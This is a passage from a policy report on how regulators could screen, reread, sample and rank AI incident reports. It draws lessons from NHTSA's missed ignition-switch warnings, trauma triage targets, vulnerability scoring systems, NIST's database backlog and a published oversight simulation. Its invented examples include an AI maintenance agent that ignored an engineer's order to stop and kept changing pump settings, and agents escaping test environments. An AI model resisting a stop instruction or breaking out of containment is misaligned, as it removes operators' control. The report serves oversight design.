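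The auditors then traced the complaints about the recalled cars. In 2013 NHTSA had begun to require advanced screeners to record their reasons for closing a complaint. Between then and the recall, it received 926 complaints about these cars, and the first reader passed on 27, or 3%. At his usual rate he would have passed on about 93. Advanced screeners noted that 11 of the 27 alleged a failure of the front air bags, but closed them with remarks such as "no actionable trend indicated" and "minimal hazard". Complaints about cars with one of the deadliest defects in the agency's history were thus less likely than average to get a second look. The 3% is not the share of real warnings that he caught, because many of the 926 complaints probably concerned other faults.

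More reading time would not have been enough. In 2007, two NHTSA employees reviewed a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had identified the ignition switch as a possible reason why the air bags failed, and had found five complaints on the agency's website about the same model's ignition turning off. Neither employee noted the connection. That November, a panel considered investigating the air bags but declined without recording why. Staff later explained that the panel had misunderstood when air bags should deploy. The panel asked a screener to monitor the problem, but he left in 2008 and his chief never reassigned the job.

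Earlier rejections also influenced what screeners proposed. One screener did not propose investigating hoods that flew open during driving, because previous proposals about hood latches had not led to investigations. Of the 32 proposals about cars and other light vehicles that NHTSA declined in 2013, 18 had no documented justification, so screeners had to guess what their managers wanted. NHTSA said in its defence that a very small staff had handled 1.6 million records in a decade and carried out investigations that led to 1,889 recalls. That is a heavy workload, but recording a reason or reassigning a monitoring task takes a few minutes.

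| | ASRS | NHTSA complaints at the 2015 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per working day | 408 (2023) | 330 (2014) |
| First reading | Two experienced analysts per report | One employee, for about half of each day |
| Record of reports not taken further | A broad category for every report | Reasons required from advanced screeners since 2013, but often missing |
| Checks on readers | A second analyst, plus checks of coding | Little supervision or feedback |
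| Power to act | Can only alert others | Can require a recall |

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, but progress was slow. DOT OIG (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan in response to an earlier audit but had not carried it out. DOT OIG (2023) reported that the office did not consistently follow its own procedures for escalating issues and still lacked guidance for other pre-investigation work. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) reported that preliminary investigations in the auditors' sample had stayed open for 617 days on average, against a target of 120. NHTSA's deputy head replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before it makes a manufacturer fix a defect.

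The office has grown. It had 41 staff in the three stages that the 2015 audit described, and a later NHTSA report gives a total of more than 90. That total may predate February 2025, when the agency laid off 4% of its roughly 800 employees (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). Complaints have stayed near the 2014 level. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* shows 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations in the year to March 2026.

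### Rereading a sample of closed reports

NHTSA learned about its mistakes from a disaster. An overseer can look for them earlier by having someone reread a random sample of the reports it has closed. Suppose it has closed 9,000 reports, and an experienced reader goes through 300 of them without finding a missed warning. If a share *p* of the closed reports were missed warnings, the chance of drawing 300 and finding none would be about

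(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so if the sample contains no missed warnings, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 9,000 is 90, so up to about 90 warnings could still have been missed. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports reread.

| Closed reports reread, with no missed warning found | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Missed warnings still possible in 9,000 | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
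|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 260 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | About 90 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 25 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 7 | 500 hours |

If the reader finds one missed warning among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 140 reports.

A random sample is much better at finding careless reading than at finding a rare catastrophe. In the earlier example, only one of the roughly 9,500 reports rejected by the original screen was a real warning, and a random sample of 300 would include it only about 3% of the time. If the first reader had wrongly closed 5% of the reports, the same sample would include about 15 of those mistakes. The person rereading should ask whether each report deserved a second look, not just whether it described a real danger. Reports that deserved one are more common, so a modest sample can measure how often the first reader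 closes them.

The overseer can also sample more heavily where a mistake would be worst. Suppose 600 of the 9,000 closed reports concern AI agents acting outside their test environments. If someone rereads a random half of those and finds no missed warnings, the overseer can be 95% confident that the 600 contain no more than four missed warnings. This check doesn't cover the other 8,400 reports, so the overseer should still draw part of its sample at random from all 9,000.

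The person who rereads a report should not see the original decision, and should ideally know things the first reader does not. A colleague who shared NHTSA's mistaken beliefs about air bags would have closed the Cobalt complaints again.

### Second readers and planted reports

Having two people read every report, as NASA's briefing describes, catches mistakes immediately. If each reader independently misses 10% of real warnings, they will both miss only 1%. But readers with the same training are not independent. Two NHTSA employees read the trooper's report, and both overlooked the same connection. An AI overseer would do better to pair a machine-learning engineer with a security specialist than with another engineer.

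The overseer must also decide what happens when the readers disagree. Suppose each one catches 90% of real warnings and passes 5% of harmless reports, as the original screen did, and that their errors are independent. If either reader can send a report forward, investigators receive 9.9 of the ten real warnings, but also about 970 false alarms. If they can investigate only 100 of these reports, chosen at random, they reach one real warning on average, compared with 1.8 from a single reader. If both readers must agree, investigators receive about 8 real warnings and 25 false alarms, and can look into all of them.

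In practice the second rule will do less well than this, because a harmless report that alarms one reader will often alarm the other. The rule also rejects about two real warnings out of ten. A sensible compromise is to send forward the reports both readers agree on and have them discuss the rest, starting with those that describe the worst possible harm. The disagreements also show managers where the guidance is unclear.

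A supervisor can measure how many real warnings readers catch by planting test reports, which sampling can hardly do when real warnings are rare. The supervisor writes a realistic report of a serious danger, or disguises an old one, and puts it in the queue without telling the readers. If they pass on 27 of 30 such reports, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. NHTSA could have used the 2003 complaint from a driver whose car shut off three times when a knee hit the keys as a test report. A contractor had filed it partly under headlight switches.

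Planted reports also test the systems that handle reports before anyone reads them. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents to NHTSA as .docx files, which the agency's screening software could not read. Of 13 GM reports that may have described the ignition defect, staff reviewed only one before the recall, and they noticed the software problem only afterwards. A planted .docx report would have exposed it within days.

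Supervisors can plant reports of only the kinds of danger they have already imagined, so a high score is weak evidence that readers will catch new kinds. Readers may also learn to recognise the tests, or resent them. Someone must withdraw each planted report before an investigator calls a company about it, and remove it from any statistics. The 2015 audit recommended quality control and documented supervision but did not mention planted reports, so the case for using them here rests more on reasoning than on results from either agency.

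### Working back from disasters

After a serious incident, an overseer can search its files for earlier reports about the same system or fault and find out what happened to each one. DOT OIG did this for the ignition switch and the NTSB for the Washington collision. The overseer can then see which missed warnings mattered most and who missed them. Sometimes the first reader handled the report well and the failure came later, as with many of the tips the Securities and Exchange Commission received about Madoff.

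Good records make it much easier to check discarded reports. NHTSA did not require its screeners to give reasons before 2013, so the auditors could not fully explain the decisions of the previous ten years. Even later, about 57% of the complaints that screeners closed in one three-month period had no recorded justification. For most closed reports, a short code for the reason, the reader's name and the date would be enough.

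Hindsight can make these reviews unfair. Anyone who knows about the ignition switch will notice a complaint that mentions a knee and a key ring, but the original reader saw it among hundreds of others. A fairer test mixes the old warnings with similar reports that weren't followed by a disaster and gives them all to people who don't know the outcome. If they can't pick out the warnings either, the overseer probably needs more information from reporters, and blaming the original reader won't help. These reviews also come too late for the people the disaster harmed. An overseer can learn without waiting for a disaster by also reviewing its files after every confirmed near miss.

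### How much error to accept

No reader catches everything, so an overseer should decide in advance how many mistakes it will tolerate. Trauma medicine has set such limits for ambulance crews, who must quickly decide which injured patients to take to a specialised trauma centre. Taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital is called under-triage, and taking a patient with lesser injuries to a trauma centre, which uses up scarce beds and surgeons, is called over-triage. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. The limit for over-triage is much higher because under-triage leads to deaths.

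Ambulance services often miss the stricter target. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults in Ontario over 11 years and reports under-triage of 63.5%. When the province introduced new guidelines, the rate immediately fell by about 15% in relative terms, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. An overseer that rewrites its guidance for first readers should keep measuring under-triage for years, since an early improvement may not last.

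A target also has to specify what it is a percentage of. In a group of 28,494 patients in Ontario, 12.3% of those with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, but 52.9% of those who arrived at trauma centres had only minor injuries. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, a study of a Stockholm hospital, compares American and Swedish rates and notes that national definitions also differ.

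The choice of figure matters even more when real warnings are rare. In the earlier example, only 0.04% of the reports the strict screen closed were real warnings, but these made up 40% of all real warnings. Overseers should publish the percentage of real warnings missed, with an estimate of its uncertainty, because it shows how likely a real warning is to get through the screen.

An AI overseer should not simply copy the medical numbers. Severe cases made up about 13% of the Ontario patients but only 0.1% of the reports in the example. Passing 35% of the harmless reports would send investigators about 3,500 false alarms for every 10,000 reports. The overseer could instead set its false-alarm limit according to how many cases its staff can investigate, and set separate detection targets for different kinds of harm. A 95% target for reports of agents escaping their test environments would be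 laborious to verify, because readers would have to catch 59 planted reports in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they were meeting it.

Hospitals can also check their triage more easily than AI overseers can. Doctors eventually examine nearly every patient, so researchers can find out which ones the ambulance crew misjudged. Nobody investigates a closed AI report further unless the overseer pays someone to do so.

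### What AI overseers can copy

Offices that receive a modest number of developers' reports should have two people read each one. This will probably be feasible for mandatory reports at first, because the American state laws set high thresholds for reporting. Public portals may bring in many more reports, and for those an office could use one reader and recheck a sample. Software might also serve as a second reader, provided that the overseer tests it on planted reports too.

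Callbacks are quick and need no new law. Cal OES cannot compel a developer to file a follow-up report, but it can telephone and ask, as ASRS does with pilots, who don't have to answer either. A ten-minute call could establish whether a model is still running and who else uses it. But the readers must know enough to ask good questions, and no one has the decades of experience with AI agents that NASA's analysts have with aircraft. Small offices may need to share specialists or arrange to consult them at short notice.

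Removing names protects people less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the largest models, so a description of an unusual test could identify the company or even the team. Destroying the original would also be unwise when investigators may need the logs. ASRS can destroy its originals because, according to NASA (2021), it is neither a whistleblowing nor an enforcement system. A similar confidential channel for AI near misses could operate alongside mandatory reporting, preferably in an office that does not impose fines.

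Limited immunity could encourage people to use that channel. Lawmakers could adapt the FAA's terms by waiving penalties for a near miss that a developer reports within ten days, with exceptions for deliberate violations, crimes and actual harm. But the FAA makes its offer to individuals whose licences are at stake, and a company might care more about lawsuits and publicity than about a fine. An engineer would also need protection from their employer, and waiving the regulator's fine does not provide it.

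Unfamiliar failures are the hardest for a first reader to judge. NHTSA's screeners did not understand when air bags should deploy, so they recorded "no actionable trend" when they should have said that they could not tell. Readers of AI incident reports will face this problem more often, because models keep failing in new ways. They should be able to mark a report "cannot judge" and send it to a specialist without proving that it is serious. When a new kind of failure becomes known, someone should also search the closed reports for earlier examples. A report in May of a model reaching the internet might reasonably have looked minor to its first reader, but after the attack on Hugging Face in July, every similar report on file deserved a second reading.

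## Scoring reports and choosing which to work on

Even after the first reading, an overseer may have far more reports than its investigators can handle, so it has to rank them. The best evidence on how to do this comes from software security. People report tens of thousands of software flaws a year, attackers use only a small share of them, and security companies record many of the attacks. Researchers can compare a ranking of flaws with what attackers did next. Nobody yet has enough records to do the same for AI reports.

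### Severity scores and predicted attacks

A publicly reported security flaw gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker could use the flaw over a network, and a formula converts the answers into the score. A common policy is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more. But Empirical Security's *EPSS* points out that CVSS measures technical severity, not the chance that anyone will attack.

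Security researchers judge such a policy by its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, found that fixing every flaw with a score of 7 or more gave coverage of about 45–65% and efficiency of about 5–7%. Attackers exploited 5.5% of all flaws, so picking flaws at random would have been about as efficient.

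The same research led to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on data such as online discussion of the flaw and scans of internet-connected systems. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the current version with CVSS on about 239,000 flaws. The CVSS policy selects about 121,000 of them, and attackers used roughly 7,300 of those in the following month. EPSS catches about as many of the flaws that attackers used by selecting some 14,300.

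Users of EPSS still have to choose a cut-off. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives results for two cut-offs from a 2024 study of an earlier version of EPSS.

| Policy | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS v4, set to similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| Earlier EPSS, 0.6 or more | Not given | About 60% | 80% |
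| Earlier EPSS, 0.1 or more | Not given | 80% | 50% |

Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in these results. The data also include only detected attacks, so a flaw that a spy agency used quietly against one target may count as unexploited. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate. Even so, these problems can't easily explain an eightfold difference in workload.

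An AI overseer cannot build an equivalent model soon because there is too little data. The existing model's developers collect evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month, while confirmed serious AI incidents number in the dozens. But the overseer can score severity and likelihood separately from the start and record what became of each report. Without those records, nobody will be able to test its scores.

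A simpler method is to give priority to the kinds of failure that have already happened. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have used. An AI overseer could keep a similar list of failures that have occurred outside tests, such as agents escaping from test environments, and move any matching report to the front. The first report of a new kind of failure would not match the list, so the overseer would still need another way to rank it.

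Scores also depend on who assigns them. Three cybersecurity specialists independently scored a random sample of flaws under CVSS for the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), with two scoring each flaw. The two agreed on every answer for only 8 of 69 flaws (12%). An AI model the inspectors tried was similarly inconsistent. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because two people can differ on one answer and still get similar scores, and NIST says its analysts get months of training and have their scores checked. But AI overseers will score less familiar failures with less established rules. They should have two people score a sample of reports, then rewrite any question on which the scorers often disagree.

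### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces numerical scores such as 7.4, which don't specify a response, with a decision tree in which a few questions lead to an action. Software companies and government agencies use different trees because they have different decisions to make. In one of CISA's versions, described by SecurityWeek, the outcomes range from "track", which requires no immediate action, to "act", which requires senior managers' involvement and a fix as soon as possible.

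In June 2026 CISA made a tree of this kind binding on federal agencies, which must now fix high-risk flaws quickly and may defer the others, according to CISA (2026). One reason was that AI is increasing the number of flaws people find and shortening the time available to fix them, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. The agency answers four questions about each flaw:

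- Is it in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would an attack give them total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the resulting deadlines. If all the answers point to danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. If attackers haven't used the flaw, can't reach the system and can't automate the attack, the fix can wait for the next major upgrade. The tree avoids the main weakness of a list of past attacks, because a flaw missing from the catalogue still gets a three-day deadline if the other three answers all point to danger. Some flaws in the catalogue get 14 days.

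CERT/CC, a centre that helps people who find flaws work with the companies responsible, also has a decision tree for choosing which incoming reports to take on. This choice is closer to an AI overseer's problem. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* sets out the tree's seven questions and three outcomes: decline the report, track it, or "coordinate", which means taking action.

Suppose an engineer at a water company reports that an AI maintenance agent ignored her instruction to stop and kept changing pump settings until she cut off its network access. The water stayed safe. She attaches the logs and says that the agent's developer has not answered her emails. Other water companies use the same agent. With the wording adapted to AI, her report goes through the tree as follows:

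| Question | Answer for this report |
|---|---|
| Is the report already public? | No |
| Has she contacted the developer? | Yes |
| Is the report credible? | Yes, the logs support her account |
| Is one developer responsible, or several? | One |
| Is the developer responding? | No |
| Could the failure repeat itself without human effort, and would each repetition affect something of concentrated value? | Yes to the first, because every copy may have the fault; no to the second, because each copy controls one small pumping station |
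| Could it significantly affect public safety? | Yes |
| **Outcome** | **Coordinate** |

Small changes to her report would alter the outcome. If the developer had been responding, CERT/CC's table would give "track". If she had posted her account online, or had not written to the developer first, it would give "decline". Those rules suit CERT/CC, which exists to help reporters and companies that have not managed to work together. They would not suit a regulator, because publishing an account of a dangerous agent does not make the agent safe, and an employee who fears dismissal may have good reasons not to contact the developer.

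CERT/CC's treatment of doubtful reports is more useful. Its written summary says it declines reports that are not credible, but its full table contains exceptions for serious dangers. If the engineer had sent an unconvincing account and no logs, the outcome would still have been "track" because of the danger to public safety. The table even gives "coordinate" for some implausible reports if the alleged danger is serious enough. An overseer that receives a badly written warning about a severe danger should likewise check it before closing it.

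CERT/CC encourages other organisations to adapt its trees to their own priorities and appetite for risk. An AI regulator could replace the first two questions with "Is the danger continuing?" and "Is someone who controls the system already containing it?" It could also add an outcome for calling the developer the same day. The engineer's report would probably qualify, since the agent is still running at other water companies and its developer is silent.

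Decision trees are quick to use and easy to explain to a reporter or a court. Of the 192 combinations of answers in CERT/CC's table, 150 lead to "decline", so the tree also removes a lot of work. But it doesn't rank reports that get the same outcome. If 300 reports reach "coordinate" and investigators can take 100, the overseer still has to choose which 100.

### Expected harm avoided per hour

A natural way to rank them is by how much harm the overseer expects to prevent with each hour of work. Let *p* be the probability that the report is right and that an investigation would prevent the harm, *h* the amount of harm and *c* the hours the investigation would take. The overseer should start with the highest value of

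*p* × *h* / *c*

Here are three invented reports, with harm counted in serious injuries.

| Report | *p* | *h* | *c* | Expected harm avoided | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a medical chatbot may recommend wrong doses | 0.02 | 1,000 | 40 hours | 20 | 0.5 |
| B: a delivery robot may not stop for pedestrians | 0.5 | 20 | 5 hours | 10 | 2 |
| C: a model may help someone make a biological weapon | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100 hours | 1,000 | 10 |

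The order is C, B, A. Report A involves twice as much expected harm as report B but takes eight times as long to investigate. In the 40 hours that A takes, investigators could handle eight reports like B and avoid 80 injuries instead of 20.

But the order depends on the smallest and least reliable number in the table, the probability for C. If the true probability is 0.0001, C's value falls to 1 and B should come first; if it is 0.00001, C's value falls to 0.1 and C should come last. Analysts cannot reliably tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand by reading a report, and AI overseers have few past cases from which to estimate either.

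A short preliminary check can make the ranking much less sensitive to this error. Suppose investigators spend the first five of C's 100 hours on a check that keeps every real danger but rules out 90% of false reports. They will spend an average of about 15 hours on reports like C, and the expected harm avoided per hour will rise from 10 to about 69. Even if the probability is ten times lower than they thought, the value is about 7, which still puts C ahead of B. When a ranking depends on a tiny probability, the overseer should usually run a short check before committing to a full investigation or setting the report aside.

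The formula also gives reporters a reason to exaggerate. A report claiming that a million people are at risk will go to the front of the queue unless the analyst assigns it a very small probability, and other reporters will learn that this works. The analyst should therefore estimate *h* from the evidence and ignore the reporter's figure. A report that offers no plausible way for the harm to happen should get a much lower *p*.

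For a decision about this week's work, *h* should be the harm that the overseer would prevent by starting now and could not prevent by starting later. If the robots in report B start work tomorrow and nobody will have access to the model in report C for six months, the overseer can work on B first, and delaying C would cause almost no extra harm.

### How long reports wait

Ranking determines who waits, but the total amount of waiting depends mostly on how close the overseer is to its full capacity. The simplest mathematical model of a queue assumes that reports arrive at random, take a variable amount of time and go to a single team. If capacity and arrivals are both rates per month, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion, in months, is

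1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The average number of unfinished reports is the number of arrivals per month multiplied by that time. For a team that can complete 100 reports a month, with 30 days to the month, the results are:

| Arrivals per month | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished reports |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

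An increase from 95 to 99 reports a month makes the average time five times as long. Delays occur even below full capacity because reports arrive unevenly. The team may have nothing to do on Monday and receive nine reports on Thursday, and it cannot save Monday's idle hours for Thursday. Keeping every investigator fully occupied therefore leads to long delays.

Ranking protects urgent reports from most of this delay. Suppose 10 of the 99 monthly reports are urgent and the team interrupts other work to deal with them. Those 10 will take about eight hours on average instead of 30 days, and the other 89 will take about 33 days. This is a very good trade-off if the overseer can recognise the urgent reports. If 120 reports arrive each month, the urgent ones will still take about eight hours, but the backlog will grow by 20 a month, and the team may never get to reports near the bottom of the ranking.

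A team with little spare capacity also recovers very slowly from an interruption. If it receives 95 reports a month and stops work for three months, it will have 285 waiting when it returns. It can reduce that number by only five a month, so it will need almost five years to catch up.

Something similar happened at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Its analysts, who work for a contractor, add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to each new CVE entry. Before 2024 they generally kept up. In February 2024 the contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

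About 13,000 entries were waiting at the start of June 2024, and NIST announced that it would clear them by the end of September. To do so, it needed to process about 6,200 entries a month, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General. By the end of 2025, it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, the backlog exceeded 27,000, and NIST had set no new date for clearing it.

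In 2025 the analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries, or about 3,500 a month, 45% more than in any previous year. The inspectors expect more than 60,000 new entries in 2026, or at least 5,000 a month. At last year's pace, the backlog would grow by at least 1,500 entries a month. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

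On 15 April, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in its vulnerability database. Its analysts will concentrate on flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, including those in CISA's catalogue and in software that NIST defines as critical (NIST, 2026). NIST labels other new entries "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved all backlogged entries published before March to a "Not Scheduled" category. Analysts will no longer routinely score a flaw's severity when the organisation that submitted it has already done so.

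NIST's new labels show users which entries nobody is working on, so they can look for the information elsewhere, but relabelling the old flaws did not make them less dangerous. NIST also admits that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and users can email to ask for an analysis. This will help mainly when somebody already suspects that a flaw matters.

An AI overseer that falls permanently behind should be equally open about it and tell reporters that it has not scheduled their reports, so that they can warn someone else. It should be much more reluctant to copy the change to severity scores. The inspectors supported relying on submitters' scores because NIST had shown them no evidence of bias, but AI developers have strong reasons to understate the severity of their own incidents.

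A ranking also needs deadlines. NIST gave priority to flaws that attackers were known to be using, but it never specified how quickly analysts should analyze them. The inspectors decided that one weekday was reasonable and found that 34% of the 226 entries they checked had taken longer. CISA's new decision tree avoids this problem because its outcomes are deadlines.

### A simulation of four ways to choose

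No AI regulator has published results from different methods of choosing reports. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca instead simulated an overseer in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025). Two of the three work at the European Commission's research centre.

The simulated overseer receives an average of 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. The program gives each report a cost, a potential damage *d*, and an accessibility *a* between 0 and 1, which represents how easily somebody could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority score is

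log(1 + *a* × *d*)

The simulation has 100 runs for each of four policies, and each run covers 15 months. The first three months establish the normal workload, and the overseer then gets enough capacity to handle half of it. Under the first-come policy, the overseer takes reports in order of arrival. Under the random policy, it picks them at random. Under the priority policy, it chooses the reports with the highest scores, and under the diversity policy, it adjusts the scores to favour a mix of risk types.

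The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last column divides the potential damage the overseer dealt with by the work it took.

| Policy | Mean potential damage per report handled | Mean cost per report handled | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

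The priority policy dealt with about three times as much damage per report as the first-come policy. Per unit of work, it dealt with about 2.4 times as much, because reports of greater damage also took more work. By that measure, the diversity policy did almost as well as the priority policy. Their difference of 3 may be chance, since the random and first-come policies should perform alike but differ by 4.

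These are good results for ranking, but the simulation makes ranking easy because the overseer knows the true damage and accessibility of every report before it chooses. The score it uses includes damage, so the selected reports are bound to be more damaging on average. Real analysts would have to guess both numbers, and poor guesses would shrink the advantage. If the guesses were unrelated to the true values, the priority policy would do no better than the random one.

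The logarithm in the score does not change which of two reports ranks higher, but it would matter if the overseer chose the set of reports with the highest total score, as the paper's formula specifies. Three reports with *a* × *d* equal to 10 have a combined score of 7.2, which beats the 6.9 of a single report worth 1,000. An overseer that followed this rule would therefore neglect the worst dangers. The published figures suggest that the program took the highest scores first instead. The reports handled under the priority policy required more resources than average, whereas a set chosen for its total score would contain mostly reports that required few.

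#### When neglected reporters give up

The second part of the simulation concerns what happens to the people whose reports the overseer ignores. Each source has an incentive level, which rises if the overseer handles more of its reports than it expected and falls if the overseer handles fewer. With *I* for the incentive, *π* for the share of reports handled, *β* for the share expected and *γ* for the speed of adjustment, next month's incentive is

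*I* + *γ*(*π* − *β*)*I*

Suppose users expect the overseer to handle half of their reports and it handles only a fifth. If *γ* is 0.2, their incentive to report falls by 6% a month and halves in about a year. The program keeps this incentive at or above 0.5, so neglected sources report less but never stop completely. The frequency of each risk also changes, falling when the overseer handles reports about that risk and recovering when the overseer neglects them.

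When policies favoured high scores, experts had more incentive to report problems, while ordinary users and public testers had less. Security and alignment problems became rarer, but content moderation and user experience problems returned. The overseer would then see fewer reports about these neglected problems just as they became more common, and might conclude that it had been right to neglect them.

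This danger is plausible, and something like it happened inside NHTSA, where a screener stopped proposing investigations of hood latches after managers had rejected earlier ones. But the simulation is not independent evidence for it, because Cebrian and colleagues assumed that reporters respond to neglect in this way and did not estimate the response from real reporters' behaviour.

They also assumed that experts report problems with much more potential damage, at least ten times as much as user reports on average with the settings in the main text. The supplement gives a setting for experts that is half as large. Either way, the policies favour experts largely because of this assumption. If the damage were the same for every source, user reports would tend to rank higher, because the program gives them an average accessibility of 0.71, compared with 0.29 for expert reports. The feedback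 would then probably discourage experts instead.

Ordinary users in the simulation also never report security, robustness or alignment problems, so it leaves out people like the engineer at the water company, unless she counts as an expert. In reality, companies that use AI systems or suffer attacks from them have been among the first to notice serious failures. An overseer that gives lower scores to everyone without technical credentials would be relying on an untested assumption.

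#### The test on ChatGPT conversations

The researchers then applied their method to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They used the 152,296 conversations that software had identified as toxic and compared only the priority and first-come policies. The overseer dealt with the most damaging and difficult conversations early under the priority policy and left easier ones for later, whereas the mix stayed much the same throughout under the first-come policy.

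This shows that the method works on a large and uneven collection of real text. It is weak evidence about incident reports, because nobody had reported these conversations to an overseer or established that they harmed anyone. The researchers calculated potential damage from each conversation's highest toxicity score and cost from the sum of its toxicity scores, so severe cases were almost certain to score high on cost. A polite exchange in which a model helped someone plan an attack might have scored close to zero on both. The researchers estimated accessibility from conversation length. The conversations also did not come from competing groups of reporters, so the researchers could not use them to test the feedback loop.

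A second test, on ToxicChat, a collection of 10,165 annotated exchanges, produced a much smaller difference. The average priority of the cases handled was 0.63 with ranking and 0.57 without it. Ranking helps most when a few reports are far worse than the rest.

### Reserving time for random and neglected reports

An overseer could use most of its capacity for the highest-ranked reports and reserve the rest for random picks and for categories it has neglected. The best argument for this is that an overseer learns only from the reports it investigates. If its guidance wrongly gives low scores to reports about AI voice-cloning, it won't investigate any of them, so it won't learn that the guidance is wrong.

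A small number of investigations can expose a large error of this kind. If 10% of the reports in a neglected category point to real dangers, investigating 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. The reserve is therefore a reasonable way to discover that a whole category deserves higher scores, but it is unlikely to find a single catastrophic report among thousands of harmless ones.

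Reserved capacity also protects the overseer against errors in its own guesses about tiny probabilities. It makes the ranking harder to exploit, because a developer that learns which words produce a low score still cannot be sure that nobody will examine its report. If Cebrian and colleagues are right about how reporters respond, reserved capacity may also encourage neglected groups to keep reporting.

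The loss from investigating some reports at random seems small in the simulation. If the overseer used 10% of its capacity at the random policy's rate of 25 and the rest at the priority policy's rate of 50, the average would be 47.5, a loss of 5%. The loss could be much larger in practice because real warnings are so rare. Ten random investigations of the reports rejected in the earlier example would have about a 0.1% chance of reaching the one real warning among them.

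Reserving time for reports drawn by lot also delays the other reports. Suppose 85 reports a month rank high enough to need an investigation, the team can complete 100, and the average time to completion is two days. If the team gives ten of its 100 places to reports it would otherwise have set aside, the average for the 85 rises to six days. An overseer already at its limit would be delaying reports it has good reason to think are serious. If one of those delays led to a death, the overseer's officials would find it hard to defend having spent the week on reports drawn by lot.

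Fixed quotas for categories may also lead reporters to describe incidents to fit a category they know is guaranteed attention. Equal quotas would waste overseers' time on categories that rarely contain anything serious.

A reserve of about 5–10% seems worthwhile for an overseer that is keeping up with its urgent reports, though the evidence does not support an exact figure. Part of the reserve could go to random picks from the reports that passed the first reading but scored too low for an investigation, since real dangers are probably more common there than among the discards. The discards can be checked by rereading them, which takes much less effort. The rest of the reserve could go to any category in which nobody has investigated a report for six months, starting with the low-effort preliminary check. Managers should be able to suspend the reserve in an emergency if they set a date for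 restoring it.

The overseer can encourage people to keep reporting by telling them what it decided and why, which takes less work than investigating more of their reports. In the simulation, reporters respond only to the share of reports handled, but a real engineer who receives a reason and a name to contact may well report again, even if nobody investigated her first report.

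## Statistical screening of drug side-effect reports

An overseer can detect some dangers only by looking at many reports together. If a 70-year-old man has a heart attack while taking a new painkiller, the overseer cannot tell from his report whether the drug caused it, because men of 70 often have heart attacks. But if heart attacks appear much more often in reports about the painkiller than in reports about other drugs, the overseer has a reason to investigate. Drug regulators have used computers to look for such patterns since the late 1990s, and researchers have compared the results with what regulators later learned about the drugs.

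### How the FDA collects and reviews reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of suspected side effects of medicines from patients, clinicians and drug companies. Patients and clinicians report voluntarily, but companies must forward the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and is not listed on the drug's label. Each reaction gets a code from a standard medical dictionary, so a computer can count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same reaction.

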